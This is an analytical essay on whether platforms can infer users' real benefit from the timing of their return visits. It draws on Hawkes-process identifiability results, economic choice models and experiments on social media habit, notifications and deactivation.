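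The model assumes that users don't influence each other. If a friend's message brings Hanna back on Thursday, the model attributes the visit to the base rate or to her earlier sessions. It also leaves out long-term addiction, which would resemble the slow effect more than the fast one, so the method might count it as utility.

More than two years after the paper appeared, nobody seems to have published a test of the model on real visit logs. The nearest precedent is *Modeling Sequential Online Interactive Behaviors with Temporal Point Process* (2018), in which Cai, Bai and colleagues fitted a Hawkes model with a short-term and a long-term effect to logs from an American shopping site and an online course. In their model, an action affects other kinds of action only within the same session, but it can affect actions of its own kind in later sessions. They report better predictions of what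 users did next and when.

This is some evidence that actual behaviour has more than one timescale. But Cai and colleagues chose the two decay rates beforehand instead of estimating them, and they did not measure whether anyone benefited. They also explain the timescales by two kinds of memory, one for particular episodes and one for general knowledge, and do not mention impulse. Very similar equations can therefore be consistent with quite different accounts of why people come back, and a good fit to the log wouldn't show which is right.

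A platform could easily misread a quick return. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) uses real return data to compare long and short sessions at nine cut-offs between 2 and 38 minutes. At every cut-off, users came back sooner after the longer sessions. The median return was about 2.2 hours sooner at the 5-minute cut-off and 2.7 hours sooner at the 20-minute one. The paper proposes that deeper activity leads to longer sessions, then faster return, then higher retention, but it notes that the data are observational. Heavy users probably have both longer sessions and shorter gaps between them, which could produce the pattern even if longer sessions don't cause faster returns. In the two-speed model, System 1 could also cause a return that comes a few hours sooner, and the platform would have to look at what happened over the following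 weeks to find out.

In later research at Meta, Bakhshi and colleagues instead asked people straight after a video how likely they were to return for more posts like it, and used the answers to help predict whether they came back the next day. They acknowledge that next-day returns and a 14-day experiment don't establish value to users over a longer period. To test the two-speed model directly, researchers would need to fit it to months of visits, ask the same users which of those sessions they were glad of, and check whether those were the ones with high estimated utility.

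## When the two sources of behaviour can be told apart

Before paying for months of tracking and surveys, a platform would want to know how much it could learn from visit times alone. Collecting more visit times will help if it merely has too few, but not if they are the wrong kind of data for telling the two sources of behaviour apart.

Suppose the platform wants to know how likely Hanna is to return within a day of watching a cooking video. After three such evenings it can't tell a 40% chance from a 60% one, but it can after a thousand. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, however, the lengths of a million sessions are no more useful than those of a hundred for working out which probability of continuing belongs to System 1.

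A model is identifiable if no two sets of parameter values give the same probabilities for everything an analyst could observe. The session-length model is not identifiable, but Agarwal and colleagues prove that their two-speed model of visits is, under certain assumptions about the user and the feed.

### From visit times to two vectors

The proof concerns the trigger, the extra arrival intensity that a single visit adds. An earlier result on Hawkes processes implies that the whole model is identifiable if only one set of parameters can produce the trigger. The proof first recovers the two decay rates, then the user's two vectors.

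After Hanna's evening of cliffhangers, the trigger is 1.6e^(−4t) + 0.1e^(−t). With unlimited data the platform would know this curve exactly, but it would still have to separate the two terms. It can do this by looking at late times. Three units of time after the session, the fast term makes up only about 0.2% of the trigger, so the curve's height and rate of decline there give the slow term almost exactly. Subtracting the slow term leaves the fast one. Agarwal and colleagues rely on a 1961 theorem by Henry Teicher, which implies that a mix of exponentials like this one can be split in only one way. Dividing each coefficient by its decay rate then gives the two infectivities, 0.4 and 0.1.

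An infectivity of 0.4 corresponds to a moreishness score of 0.6. If Hanna's moreishness vector is (a, b) and the cliffhangers have the vector (0.5, −0.5), then 0.5a − 0.5b = 0.6. The true vector, (0.8, −0.4), satisfies this equation, but so does (0.6, −0.6). Suppose she spends another evening on videos with the vector (0.5, 0.5), and its fast infectivity is 0.3. That gives 0.5a + 0.5b = 0.2, and only (0.8, −0.4) satisfies both equations. The slow infectivities fix her utility vector in the same way. With ten features, the platform needs ten kinds of session that span the content space, meaning that none is a combination of the others.

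The published proof uses one symbol for both the time of a session and the time elapsed since that session. Read literally, the proof has a gap in its second step, because content that changed over time in just the right way could hide a difference between two candidate vectors. Using a separate symbol for each time closes the gap, so the theorem looks sound.

### What the theorem requires of the feed

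One assumption is that a known rule converts a session's scores into its infectivities. Agarwal and colleagues use a straight-line rule and believe that any one-to-one rule would work. In practice nobody knows the rule. Theirs doesn't allow a bad evening to make Hanna less likely to return. If one did, the fitted vectors would be wrong however much data was used.

The sessions must also be varied enough to span the content space, much as the explanatory variables in a regression must vary separately. Suppose that videos on the app with more suspense always had correspondingly less instruction, so that each session's vector was a multiple of (1, −1). The platform would learn only that a − b = 1.2, and (0.8, −0.4) and (0.6, −0.6) would fit equally well however many sessions it observed. If one video in ten thousand broke the pattern, (a, b) would be identifiable, but the platform might need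 centuries of visits to estimate it.

Agarwal and colleagues assume that the content shown doesn't depend on when the user arrived in the past, and they call this assumption crucial. The feed may reflect the user's tastes and include random choices, so long as these are independent of earlier arrivals. Real feeds break this condition. Facebook's ranking, for example, uses the number of recent days on which a person has opened Facebook. A platform that estimated Hanna's utility vector from her visits and then ranked videos by it would break the condition as soon as it updated her feed.

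If a platform breaks one of the theorem's assumptions, the theorem no longer applies, but the estimates can still be useful. If the equation for arrivals were exactly right, the analyst could still account for what the feed had shown at each visit. The risk is that factors missing from the equation will distort the estimates.

Suppose that content has no effect on Hanna's visits. She opens the app once a day on average during 100 days of holiday, and once every five days during 100 days of work. The app shows her cliffhangers if she has visited in the past 24 hours and instruction if she hasn't. Most cliffhanger sessions will then fall in the holidays. She will return an average of 1.2 days after watching cliffhangers and 2.2 days after watching instruction, and a model that doesn't account for holidays will attribute the difference to the videos. If the app had chosen between the two at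 random, the averages would have been the same.

### Which effect is utility

The theorem separates a fast component from a slow one. Interpreting the slow component as utility is an assumption that the proof does not support.

The two systems enter the equation for arrivals in the same way, so swapping Hanna's moreishness and utility vectors, along with their decay rates, leaves the probability of every visit history unchanged. The same kind of swap makes session length unusable as a signal. Agarwal and colleagues rule it out by requiring the System 2 effect to decay more slowly, which identifies the vector with the slower decay as utility.

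Suppose Hanna has got into the habit of watching cliffhangers in bed. Each evening she does so strengthens the habit for weeks, although she wishes she would read instead. A good recipe video brings her back the next morning to check the quantities and then has no further effect. Cliffhangers now have the slow effect and recipes the fast one. The model fits her visits just as well as if she had valued the cliffhangers, so it counts the lasting habit as utility, and the platform fills her feed with more cliffhangers. More data would only make the platform more confident in the wrong ranking.

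A platform that relies on return visits can also undervalue what helps a user. A video that shows Hanna how to stop a tap dripping might be the most useful thing she watches all year, but it gives her no reason to come back.

In their model of breaks, Saig and Rosenfeld use the user's rating of each item as its utility, and an unknown function turns the rating into a change in the visit rate. This at least ties "utility" to an opinion the user has expressed, but it requires ratings as well as visit times.

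### When the two effects fade at similar speeds

Even if the slow effect really is utility, the platform can recover it only if the fast effect fades noticeably sooner. Agarwal and colleagues tested this in simulation by holding the slow decay rate at 1 and varying the fast one from 1 to 5. They measured the error in each estimated vector as its distance from the true vector, divided by the true vector's length. When the decay rates were equal, the error in both vectors was very high, although the estimates of the base rate and the decay rates were reasonable. The error fell steadily as the fast rate increased and levelled off at a rate of about 4.

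When the decay rates are equal, the trigger is (α₁ + α₂)βe^(−βt), so only the sum of the two infectivities can be inferred from visit times. That sum depends on the user's vectors only through u₁ + u₂, which Agarwal and colleagues use to represent engagement in their other experiments. Visit times would then provide no more information about utility than engagement does.

When the decay rates are close but not equal, the model is identifiable but the evidence is weak. At rates of 1.2 and 1, Hanna's moreish evening would add only about 12% more to the arrival intensity than her useful one at first, and 12% less after two units of time. The platform would need a very large number of returns to detect such small differences among ordinary visits.

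In their experiment, Agarwal and colleagues used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all for one simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many sessions. They don't claim that this is the minimum needed, but real users supply so much less that the method would almost certainly have to use data from other people as well.

### Pooling people who differ

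Agarwal and colleagues propose combining users into a "super user", which would supply more data. But people who like the same videos may still visit at very different rates, and combining their data can create an effect that none of them shows individually.

Suppose that half the gaps in a pooled log come from people who visit at a constant rate of once a day, and half from people with a constant rate of 0.1 visits a day. No visit influences any other. The pooled hazard is 0.55 a day immediately after a visit, 0.36 after one day, 0.23 after two and 0.11 after five. It falls only because the frequent visitors return first, which may also explain the falling baseline among Last.fm listeners. Someone who thought the log came from one person would see what seemed to be a burst of interest set off by each visit and fading within days.

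These gaps also follow a mix of two exponentials, the form central to the identifiability proof. An analyst could correctly recover the rates 1 and 0.1 and then mistake two groups of people for two systems inside one person. If the frequent visitors mostly watched suspense and the others mostly watched instruction, the analyst might also conclude that suspense has a strong, brief pull.

Giving each user a separate base rate and sharing only the vectors would remove much of the problem, but the platform would have to estimate each base rate well. With fifteen visits at a constant rate, the estimate has a standard error of about a quarter of its value, so much of the difference between people would remain. Separate base rates also wouldn't help with changes over time, such as Hanna's holidays.

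Economists have long faced the same difficulty. Someone who bought a brand of coffee last month is more likely to buy it this month, either because buying it changed her or because she has always liked it. Zielnicki and colleagues trace the problem of separating these explanations to work by James Heckman in 1981. The usual approach is to allow for wide differences in people's tastes and attribute only the remaining persistence to past choices. An analyst who doesn't allow for enough variation in tastes will therefore overestimate the effect of habit.

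Lee and colleagues found that how long a customer took to return last time was the best single predictor of how long they would take next time. This could be because a quick return makes another more likely, or because some people always need a plumber more often than others.

A platform that solved Heckman's problem would know when an earlier visit had caused a later one. It would still not know whether the earlier visit had created a habit or given the user something worth coming back for.

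### Many possible wants behind the same behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) suppose that an observer knows what a person would do in every possible situation. The observer wants to split this behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes.

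Without some restriction on the planner, any reward function fits any behaviour. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores the wants and always produces the observed behaviour. Three extreme explanations of Hanna's evening all fit perfectly:

- She wants nothing in particular and simply behaves this way.
- At every moment she wants exactly what she does, and she is perfectly rational.
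- She hates everything she does, and she is perfectly irrational.

The second is the revealed-preference assumption in its most extreme form. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations doesn't help to choose between them. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. A program that already contains Hanna's behaviour needs only a few more lines to produce any of these three. For any realistic account of what she wants and how she falls short, there is another of about the same length in which she wants the exact opposite and her planner is reversed to match.

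They also argue that a realistic account must be much longer than the extreme ones, because it has to include details such as how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision. They offer this as a conjecture, supported by examples such as people's disagreements about what counts as rational. But the result about opposite wants doesn't depend on this conjecture, and it is enough to show that a platform can't use simplicity to determine whether Hanna would be grateful for another video.

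This is consistent with the identifiability theorem, because Agarwal and colleagues get a unique answer by restricting in advance how wants can affect visits. Armstrong and Mindermann call such restrictions normative assumptions when they encode judgements about what people want and what counts as roughly rational, since observation alone can't supply those judgements. They point out that people routinely judge one another's mistakes and often agree, so people must share assumptions of this kind.

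Relying on such an assumption is therefore not a defect in itself. Hardly anyone would take seriously the idea that Hanna hates everything she does, and a platform can safely rule it out. The assumption that long-lasting effects come from utility is much less secure, because everyone knows of habits that people keep for years and would like to break.

### How much the future counts

Economists face a narrower form of the problem when they try to measure how much people care about the future. Their dynamic discrete choice models describe someone who repeatedly chooses among several options, weighing what each offers now against its later consequences. The discount factor, d, is the weight this person puts on the next period, which is 0 if they ignore the future and close to 1 if they care about it almost as much as the present.

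John Rust showed in 1994 that choices alone don't in general identify a dynamic discrete choice model. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) shows that an analyst can assume any discount factor, any distribution for the random influences on choice, and any values for one reference option, and exactly one set of values for the other options will then reproduce the data.

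Suppose Hanna opens the app on 73% of evenings, and doing so lowers her well-being the next day by 2 units. In the standard model, 73% means that opening the app is worth 1 unit more to her than not opening it, after she discounts the next day's loss. If d is the weight she gives to the next day's well-being, her immediate pleasure from opening the app must be 1 + 2d.

| Discount factor | Immediate pleasure that fits | Pleasure minus the full cost |
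|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.8 |

All three rows predict the same choices. The app leaves her worse off in the top row, where she ignores tomorrow, and better off in the bottom row, where she gives tomorrow nearly its full weight.

To choose between the rows, the analyst needs something that changes the future cost of opening the app without changing the immediate pleasure. Suppose that on some evenings Hanna knows she has an early shift, which raises the next day's cost from 2 to 3 but doesn't change how fun the videos are. If she opens the app on 62% of those evenings, the value of opening it has fallen from 1 to 0.5. One extra unit of future cost therefore lowers that value by half a unit, so d is 0.5 and her immediate pleasure is 2.

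Abbring and Daljord (2020), in *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models*, study the general strategy of inferring the discount factor from variation that affects future payoffs but not current ones. They cite research on textbooks, for example, where the expected resale price affects what a student will get for a book later but not how useful it is now. They find that such variation usually narrows the discount factor to a few possible values, but not always to one. Over many periods, the discount factor enters the calculation repeatedly, so more than one value can solve the resulting equation.

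Present bias makes inference harder because the analyst must estimate the extra weight people put on immediate outcomes as well as their discount factor. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses two sources of variation to get two equations for these two unknowns, but the equations can again have several solutions. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2021) assumes that people fully foresee their own present bias, because choice data don't record what people expected to do. Logs of return visits don't record those expectations either.

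The result closest to the problem of return times is in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019), which studies what an analyst can learn from when people act. In its setting, timing reveals present bias only if the analyst imposes technical restrictions on how payoffs vary, and the paper finds no convincing economic reason for these restrictions in most contexts. It also considers richer data, such as how much people would pay to keep the decision open. The two-speed model is not a model of present bias, so this result doesn't directly refute it. But in both cases, inferring something about self-control from timing depends on the mathematical form the analyst chooses.

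### What random variation adds

A platform has an advantage over an economist with a fixed dataset because it can change what people see. The Netflix study by Zielnicki and colleagues shows how much this can achieve.

Zielnicki and colleagues' model scores each title for each user on each day, based on how well the title matches the user's tastes, plus a bonus if Netflix recommends it prominently. The effect of the recommendation is hard to separate from taste because Netflix recommends titles to people who would probably have watched them anyway. But the recommender also makes some random choices to gather data. The researchers control for all the information the recommender had about a user and a title, and treat the remaining differences in exposure as if they were random.

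The researchers then checked their model with a randomised experiment. For five weeks, each of eight groups of about a million users saw more titles from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, in place of randomly chosen titles from other categories. The researchers fitted the model to a control group and predicted where the displaced viewing would go, including how much of it Netflix would lose. The predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual results. This is good evidence that the model captures how recommendations affect users' choices, and not just how well the recommender predicts them.

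The model let the researchers compare the chance that a user watches a title Netflix recommended to them with the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. The difference has three parts.

| Part | Share of the difference | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | 51.3% | The chosen users were already more likely to watch the title |
| Exposure | 6.8% | A recommendation makes an average user more likely to watch |
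| Targeting | 41.9% | A recommendation has a larger effect on the chosen users than on average ones |

About half of the difference would therefore exist without any recommendation. An analyst who only compared viewers who saw a recommendation with viewers who didn't would attribute the whole difference to the recommendation.

The large share attributed to targeting depends partly on the form of the model. Each title's bonus is the same for every user, but a bonus that raises a 1% chance of watching to about 3% would raise a 10% chance to 25%. So the main reason targeted users respond more is that they were already more likely to watch. Zielnicki and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't account for some people being more suggestible than others, which is the difference that would matter most to someone worried about impulse.

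Random variation also helps with Heckman's problem. If chance led only one of two similar people to watch a crime series, the series is likely to have caused a later difference in their viewing. But Zielnicki and colleagues say they are more interested in how preferences change than in separating habit from fixed taste. Their model summarises each person by what they have watched, so it represents an old taste and a newly acquired one in the same way.

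"Engagement" in the Netflix study means the chance that a user watches something on a given day, which is closer to a return visit than clicks or minutes are. The model estimates that random recommendations would reduce it by 16%, recommendations of the most popular titles by 12%, and an older personalised method by 4%. These estimates describe daily choices over 35 days and don't measure how one evening's viewing affects visits two months later. The "utility" in the model is whatever makes people choose a title, including the boost a title gets from being recommended.

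A platform could run a similar experiment by randomly varying the kinds of video in people's sessions and tracking when they return over the next several months. Randomly chosen content wouldn't depend on past arrivals or on fixed differences between people, and the platform could make the sessions as varied as the theorem requires. Such an experiment could be practical, since the changes in the Netflix experiment were about as large as those in the company's routine tests.

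Such an experiment could show that cliffhangers cause extra visits for two days and instructional videos do so for two months, or the reverse. It would not show which visits people were glad to have made, because a video that creates a lasting habit and one that provides lasting value could have the same effect on when people return.

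## Why people return to platforms that do not benefit them

Suppose a platform ran that experiment and found that cliffhangers kept bringing Hanna back for two months. She might value them, but she might also be returning out of habit, because her friends use the app, because her phone buzzed, or because leaving would be too difficult. Some of these causes produce recognisable patterns in the timing of her visits. Researchers have measured several of the causes in experiments, mostly by paying people to change how they use social media.

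### Habit and weak self-control

Economists usually treat addiction as a combination of habit formation and self-control problems. With habit formation, using something now raises demand for it later. With a self-control problem, people use more in the moment than they would have chosen in advance. Either can occur alone. A pianist who is glad she practices every day may have a habit without a self-control problem, while a guest who overeats at one wedding a year has trouble with self-control but hasn't formed a habit.

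In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults in the spring of 2020. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start they averaged 153 minutes a day.

The researchers offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks, and then stopped paying. Without habit formation, use should have returned to normal as soon as the payments ended. Separately, they gave a random 60% of participants an optional tool for setting daily limits on their own apps, with changes taking effect the next day. People who trusted themselves to do tomorrow what they would choose today would have no reason to set a limit.

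| Treatment | Period | Change in daily use |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The three weeks with payments | −56 minutes (39%) |
| Payment | The next three weeks | −19 minutes |
| Payment | The three weeks after that | −12 minutes |
| Limits | All twelve weeks | −22 minutes (16%) |

The researchers found evidence of habit formation and self-control problems. In the final weeks, 78% of the people with the tool still had limits that would have reduced their original use. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

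The limits' effect on use reflects the direct effect of weak self-control, but a lapse today also increases use tomorrow by strengthening the habit. Allcott and colleagues estimate from how the payment's effect faded that an extra minute a day for three weeks leads to 0.34 extra minutes a day in the next three weeks, 0.10 in the three weeks after that, and so on. For someone who has always used the apps for an extra minute a day, these effects add up to about 0.49 minutes today. The limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks. If E is the full long-run effect of weak self-control, then E = 24.3 + 0.49E, so E is about 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use.

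The 31% is less certain than the 16% in the table because it depends on the model. If habits magnify lapses in this way, the effect of the limits should have grown as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues point out this tension and suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have faded. But most of the alternative assumptions they tried give a figure above 31%. The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting limits, which probably made the tool more effective than it would be on its own.

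People also vary widely around the average. In a 2026 policy brief, also titled *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that weak self-control adds less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

The experiment measured minutes, but a platform that learns from users' returns measures the number of visits. A limit could stop Hanna from opening the app a fifth time, or it could just shorten her fourth visit. The share of return visits due to weak self-control could therefore be higher or lower than 31%.

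Even so, the results suggest that a habit would appear in a record of return times as returns that continue for weeks. The payment's effect was still visible between three and six weeks after the money stopped, long enough that the two-speed model would probably count such a habit as utility. Weak self-control alone would produce quick returns that soon died away, but these participants seem to have had both weak self-control and a habit.

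The experiment also bears on Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption that users know what their visits are worth and stay away from a platform that harms them. People who received neither treatment underestimated their use over the next three weeks by only about 4%, and the paid group correctly predicted that the payment would have a lasting effect. But the paid group hardly acted on this knowledge. They knew about the payment three weeks ahead and could have cut down early to make the paid weeks easier, yet their early reduction was only about 12% of what the model predicts for people who take their habits fully into account. Hanna could therefore predict her evening use of an app quite accurately and still return to it when it leaves her worse off.

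### A simulation of habitual overuse

Habit can also keep people returning when part of them expects a bad outcome. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, study this in a simulation presented at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. Their artificial users learn by trial and error and value each action by the rule

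value = β · (planned value) + (1 − β) · (habitual value)

The planned value of an action is based on the consequences a person expects, and the habitual value is based on how rewarding the action has been in the past. The planned value has weight β and the habitual value has weight 1 − β. Suppose that opening the app has a planned value of −2 for Hanna, because she expects to lose sleep, and a habitual value of 3. If β is 0.7, the total is −0.5 and she doesn't open the app. If β is 0.3, the total is 1.5 and she opens it, even though she still expects to lose sleep.

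In the simulation, a short visit has about an even chance of turning into a long one, which can have harmful after-effects. When the recommender maximised engagement, users who found most content addictive mostly ended up overusing the platform, while users who found most content non-addictive gradually left. Judged by retention, the platform would have appeared to serve the first group better.

Much of this result comes from how the researchers set up the simulated world. The action that leads to social media is called "Drug", and the actions that improve well-being take place elsewhere, so leaving is nearly always the healthy choice. The simulation shows that habit can make retention misleading, but it can't show how often this happens with real users.

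### When everyone returns because everyone else does

Even people who aren't acting on impulse or habit can return to a platform they wish didn't exist. If Hanna's friends plan their weekends on an app, she misses out by staying off it, even if she would have been happier had none of them joined.

For *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues surveyed American college students who used TikTok or Instagram in the summer of 2023. They asked how much money the students would need to give up their accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked how much the students would need if the researchers were also offering to pay other participating students at their university to leave. Finally, they asked how much the students would pay, or would need to receive, to have all these students leave, themselves included. The students had a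 reason to answer honestly because their answers could determine whether they received a real offer.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed if others are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would rather everyone left | 60% | 46% |

The TikTok averages show how the trap works. If a campus without TikTok is set at $0, using TikTok when everyone else does is worth −$24 to the average user. Leaving alone would cost this user another $55, bringing the total to −$79, so they do better by returning, whatever they think of the app. Users could get back to $0 only by all leaving together.

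Hanna's visits have positive utility here because the alternative was an evening when her friends used the app without her. Even if return times gave a perfect estimate of her utility, that estimate wouldn't reveal the trap, because it would compare using the app with staying away, not with a world where the app didn't exist.

Social pressure from friends should make users' visits follow their friends' activity, and this pressure may last as long as the friends stay. But visits would show the same pattern if users enjoyed their friends' posts. An experiment that changes one person's feed can't separate pressure from enjoyment, because that person's friends remain on the app in both conditions. A platform would need to vary the activity of whole groups of friends, and would still have to ask people whether they were glad of the change.

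*Product market traps in social media*, a policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), reports why users who wished everyone would leave a platform still used it. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 40% of these users on TikTok and 76% on Instagram. The researchers also ran the experiment with navigation apps, in case students disliked technology companies in general or gave odd answers to unusual questions. Students valued the existence of these apps, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them.

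It is clearer that the trap exists than how large it is. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in the study. Among Instagram users who declined, 39% said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57% of those who took part. Answers also depended on the wording of the question. Although 60% of TikTok users in the study put a negative value on its presence on campus, only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Students also had to imagine a mass departure that would happen only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of their university, and those asked about Instagram put the chance of this at about 45% on average. It seems safe to say that many student users would rather their whole circle left, but not that most social media users would.

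### Notifications

A platform can also bring people back by sending them notifications. These are easier to study than habit or social pressure because the platform records when it sends each one and can withhold some at random.

Notifications can badly distort a model of return times that ignores them. If an app sent a reminder after exactly three days away, many users would return on the third day, and the model's estimates would show their interest reviving after three days. Real systems are subtler. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* lists among its signals the time since a person was last active and the predicted likelihood that they will open the app after a notification. *TIM* (2024) describes a system that schedules a whole day's notifications on the video app Kuaishou to get as many clicks as possible. The system learns separate patterns for work days and rest days. If a Kuaishou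 user comes back at nine every evening, the regularity may reflect both the user's routine and the system's schedule.

A platform could estimate how many visits notifications cause by comparing people who keep them on with people who turn them off. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) tested this approach at Twitter against the results of randomised experiments. For both emails and push notifications chosen by an algorithm, the comparison got the direction of the effect wrong, even after adjusting for other user differences. People who change their settings are unusual in ways that the available data don't capture. Only 1% to 10% of users had opted out of each feature.

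Randomised experiments suggest that platforms often send more notifications than they need to. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post that quotes an account by Meta's data scientists, describes a test in which some Facebook users received only a few notifications. Their visits fell at first, but over the year-long test visits gradually recovered and ended higher than those of people who received the usual number. The data scientists say that satisfaction and use both increased because users were disrupted less.

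Use may also have risen because people who no longer expected a notification opened the app more often to check that they hadn't missed anything. Such visits wouldn't be worth much. The reported rise in satisfaction suggests this isn't the full explanation, but the quoted account doesn't give the size of either increase.

Other experiments support this conclusion. *Should I send this notification?* (2022) reports a test at Twitter of a system that weighs the long-term effect of each push notification. In the best-performing group, the system sent fewer notifications, people opened a larger share of them, and more people used Twitter each day. On Instagram, Meta (2022) switched from sending the notifications people were most likely to click to sending those most likely to change what people did. It sent substantially fewer notifications, and engagement did not decline. Many of the people who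 clicked on the old notifications would probably have opened Instagram anyway, so counting clicks overstates how many returns notifications cause.

People may also put up with more notifications than they want. *Productive, Anxious, Lonely* (2016) describes an experiment in which participants went without push notifications for 24 hours. Phone users rarely change their notification settings, but more than half the participants reduced the number they received afterwards. If many people would choose fewer notifications after trying a day without them, a return prompted by a notification is poor evidence that the previous visit was worthwhile.

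### The costs of leaving

Switching services is a nuisance, so some people stay with one they would not choose today. They would have to rebuild playlists, find the same people again and learn a new app. Suppose a rival app would be worth 1 unit a week more to Hanna, but switching would take her 30 units of effort straight away. Over a year she would gain 52 units, or 22 after subtracting the effort. If she counts all later benefits at half their value, as in the earlier example of present bias, the 52 units seem like only 26, which is less than the effort of switching, so she stays.

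People also find it hard to leave a platform while their friends are still on it. In the campus experiment, the payment users needed to leave TikTok fell by 29% when the researchers were also asking other students to leave, and for Instagram it fell by 21%. These figures probably understate the role of friends, because some students would have refused to leave and many friends were at other universities. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and Jiménez-Durán find that people value other social apps much more if everyone loses TikTok than if only they do, partly because their friends and favourite creators would move too. So an app that looks like a poor alternative to one user could be a good one if enough people switched together.

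These experiments cover the social side of lock-in but not the effort of moving playlists or contacts to another platform. That effort would matter most on services where people have built up a lot of such data over the years, and least on a video feed that can learn a new user's tastes in an evening.

Users who are locked in to a platform should visit steadily, respond little to changes in its quality, and leave for good if a much better alternative appears. The Facebook users whose feed lacked some quality filters fit the first part of this pattern, since their activity fell below other users' only in the long run. But the delay would be much the same if they visited out of habit or were slow to notice the difference.

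People may return to a platform because their alternatives are poor, even when switching takes no effort. Suppose Hanna's Tuesday football is worth 20 to her and an evening of videos is worth 15, so she plays football. When the pitch closes, her best remaining alternative to videos is worth 5, so she starts opening the app on Tuesdays. Each visit leaves her 10 better off than staying away would, and her returns correctly reflect that. But she is 5 worse off than when she played football. The platform's operators would be wrong to infer from her new visits that the videos have improved, because only her alternatives have changed.

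### Satisfied users who don't come back

A platform that infers what users want from their return visits can also undervalue what helps them. Someone who has found a job stops visiting the job site, and someone whose question has been answered has no reason to ask it again.

Suppose that users of job site A find a job at a rate of 0.25 a week and give up at a rate of 0.05 a week. On site B the rates are reversed. Both sites lose users at a total rate of 0.3 a week, so about 30% are still active on each after four weeks. Return times would look identical on the two sites, yet five in six of the people who leave site A have found a job, compared with one in six on site B.

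If site A then doubled the rate at which people found jobs, only 11% of its users would still be active after four weeks. Retention would fall sharply even though the change helped nearly everyone. To avoid mistaking the improvement for a failure, the site needs to find out why people left, for example by asking them or recording accepted job offers.

When a service meets an occasional need, the number of visits depends on how often the need arises and how often the person chooses that service. Suppose Hanna needs a tradesman twice a year and always uses the same home-repair marketplace. Her neighbour needs ten repairs a year but uses the marketplace for only four of them. The neighbour visits twice as often, although Hanna is the more loyal customer. Interpreting their visits would require knowing how many repairs each of them needed.

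The period over which a platform measures retention matters for the same reason. If every customer of a tax-filing service came back each April, the service would measure zero retention over 60 days, the limit that Kapoor and colleagues used for music listeners, and 100% retention over 13 months.

A quick return can be a sign of failure. If Hanna asks a search engine how to reset her boiler and returns two minutes later with the same question in different words, the first answer probably didn't work. A Hawkes model would credit the unhelpful answer with triggering another visit.

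These errors are probably small for a service people use mainly for entertainment, because people want to be entertained every day. They are large for job sites, repair services and anything else people use to finish a task. Many platforms serve both purposes. A video app that compared recipes, repair guides and comedy by how soon people returned would favour comedy, even if viewers valued all three equally.

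### Paying people to leave

Several experiments have paid people to leave a platform or use it less, and on average those people felt slightly better. If returning were a reliable sign of value, they should have felt worse. The first two rows of the table come from earlier deactivation studies that Allcott and colleagues summarise in their policy brief, and the other two come from their own experiment.

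| Treatment | Effect on well-being (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Four weeks without Facebook | +0.09 |
| Five additional weeks without Facebook or Instagram | about +0.05 |
| Three weeks of payments for using six kinds of app less | +0.09 |
| Self-set limits on apps | +0.04 (not statistically significant) |

Allcott and colleagues estimate that 0.09 is 25% to 40% of the effect of psychological interventions such as self-help or individual therapy. In their own experiment, the improvement came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. They found no clear change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The payment's effect on well-being is also only weakly significant after a correction for testing several outcomes.

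The payment experiment gives little evidence about the hours people kept. Participants chose which use to give up and presumably dropped what they valued least, since a payment of $2.50 an hour was enough to cut total use by 39%. The Facebook deactivation is a stricter test because people lost the hours they valued as well. But people in these studies left while most of their friends stayed, so the results don't show how they would have felt if everyone had left together.

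The payment experiment also shows how retention can fall when users are doing better by their own standards. By the end of the paid weeks, the gap between actual and desired phone use had narrowed by about 9 percentage points among paid participants, relative to the others. They kept using the six kinds of app less for at least six more weeks, which a platform would have recorded as declining interest.

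There is also good evidence that people return because they get something of value. In the campus experiment, 92% of TikTok users and 86% of Instagram users wanted money to leave the platform for four weeks while others stayed. They made that choice in advance and away from the feed, so it is less likely to reflect a passing impulse than a decision to watch one more video. Even if weak self-control accounts for 31% of use, people would still choose the other 69%.

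The policy brief estimates that overuse from weak self-control costs American users about $20 billion a year, and cites estimates that individual platforms give them benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion. On these figures, people can overuse a platform and still gain a good deal from it. But the benefit estimates are based on how much people would need to be paid to give up a platform while others keep it, so they include the harm of being left out. Once that harm is subtracted, the apparent gain becomes a loss for some users on the campuses that Bursztyn and colleagues studied.

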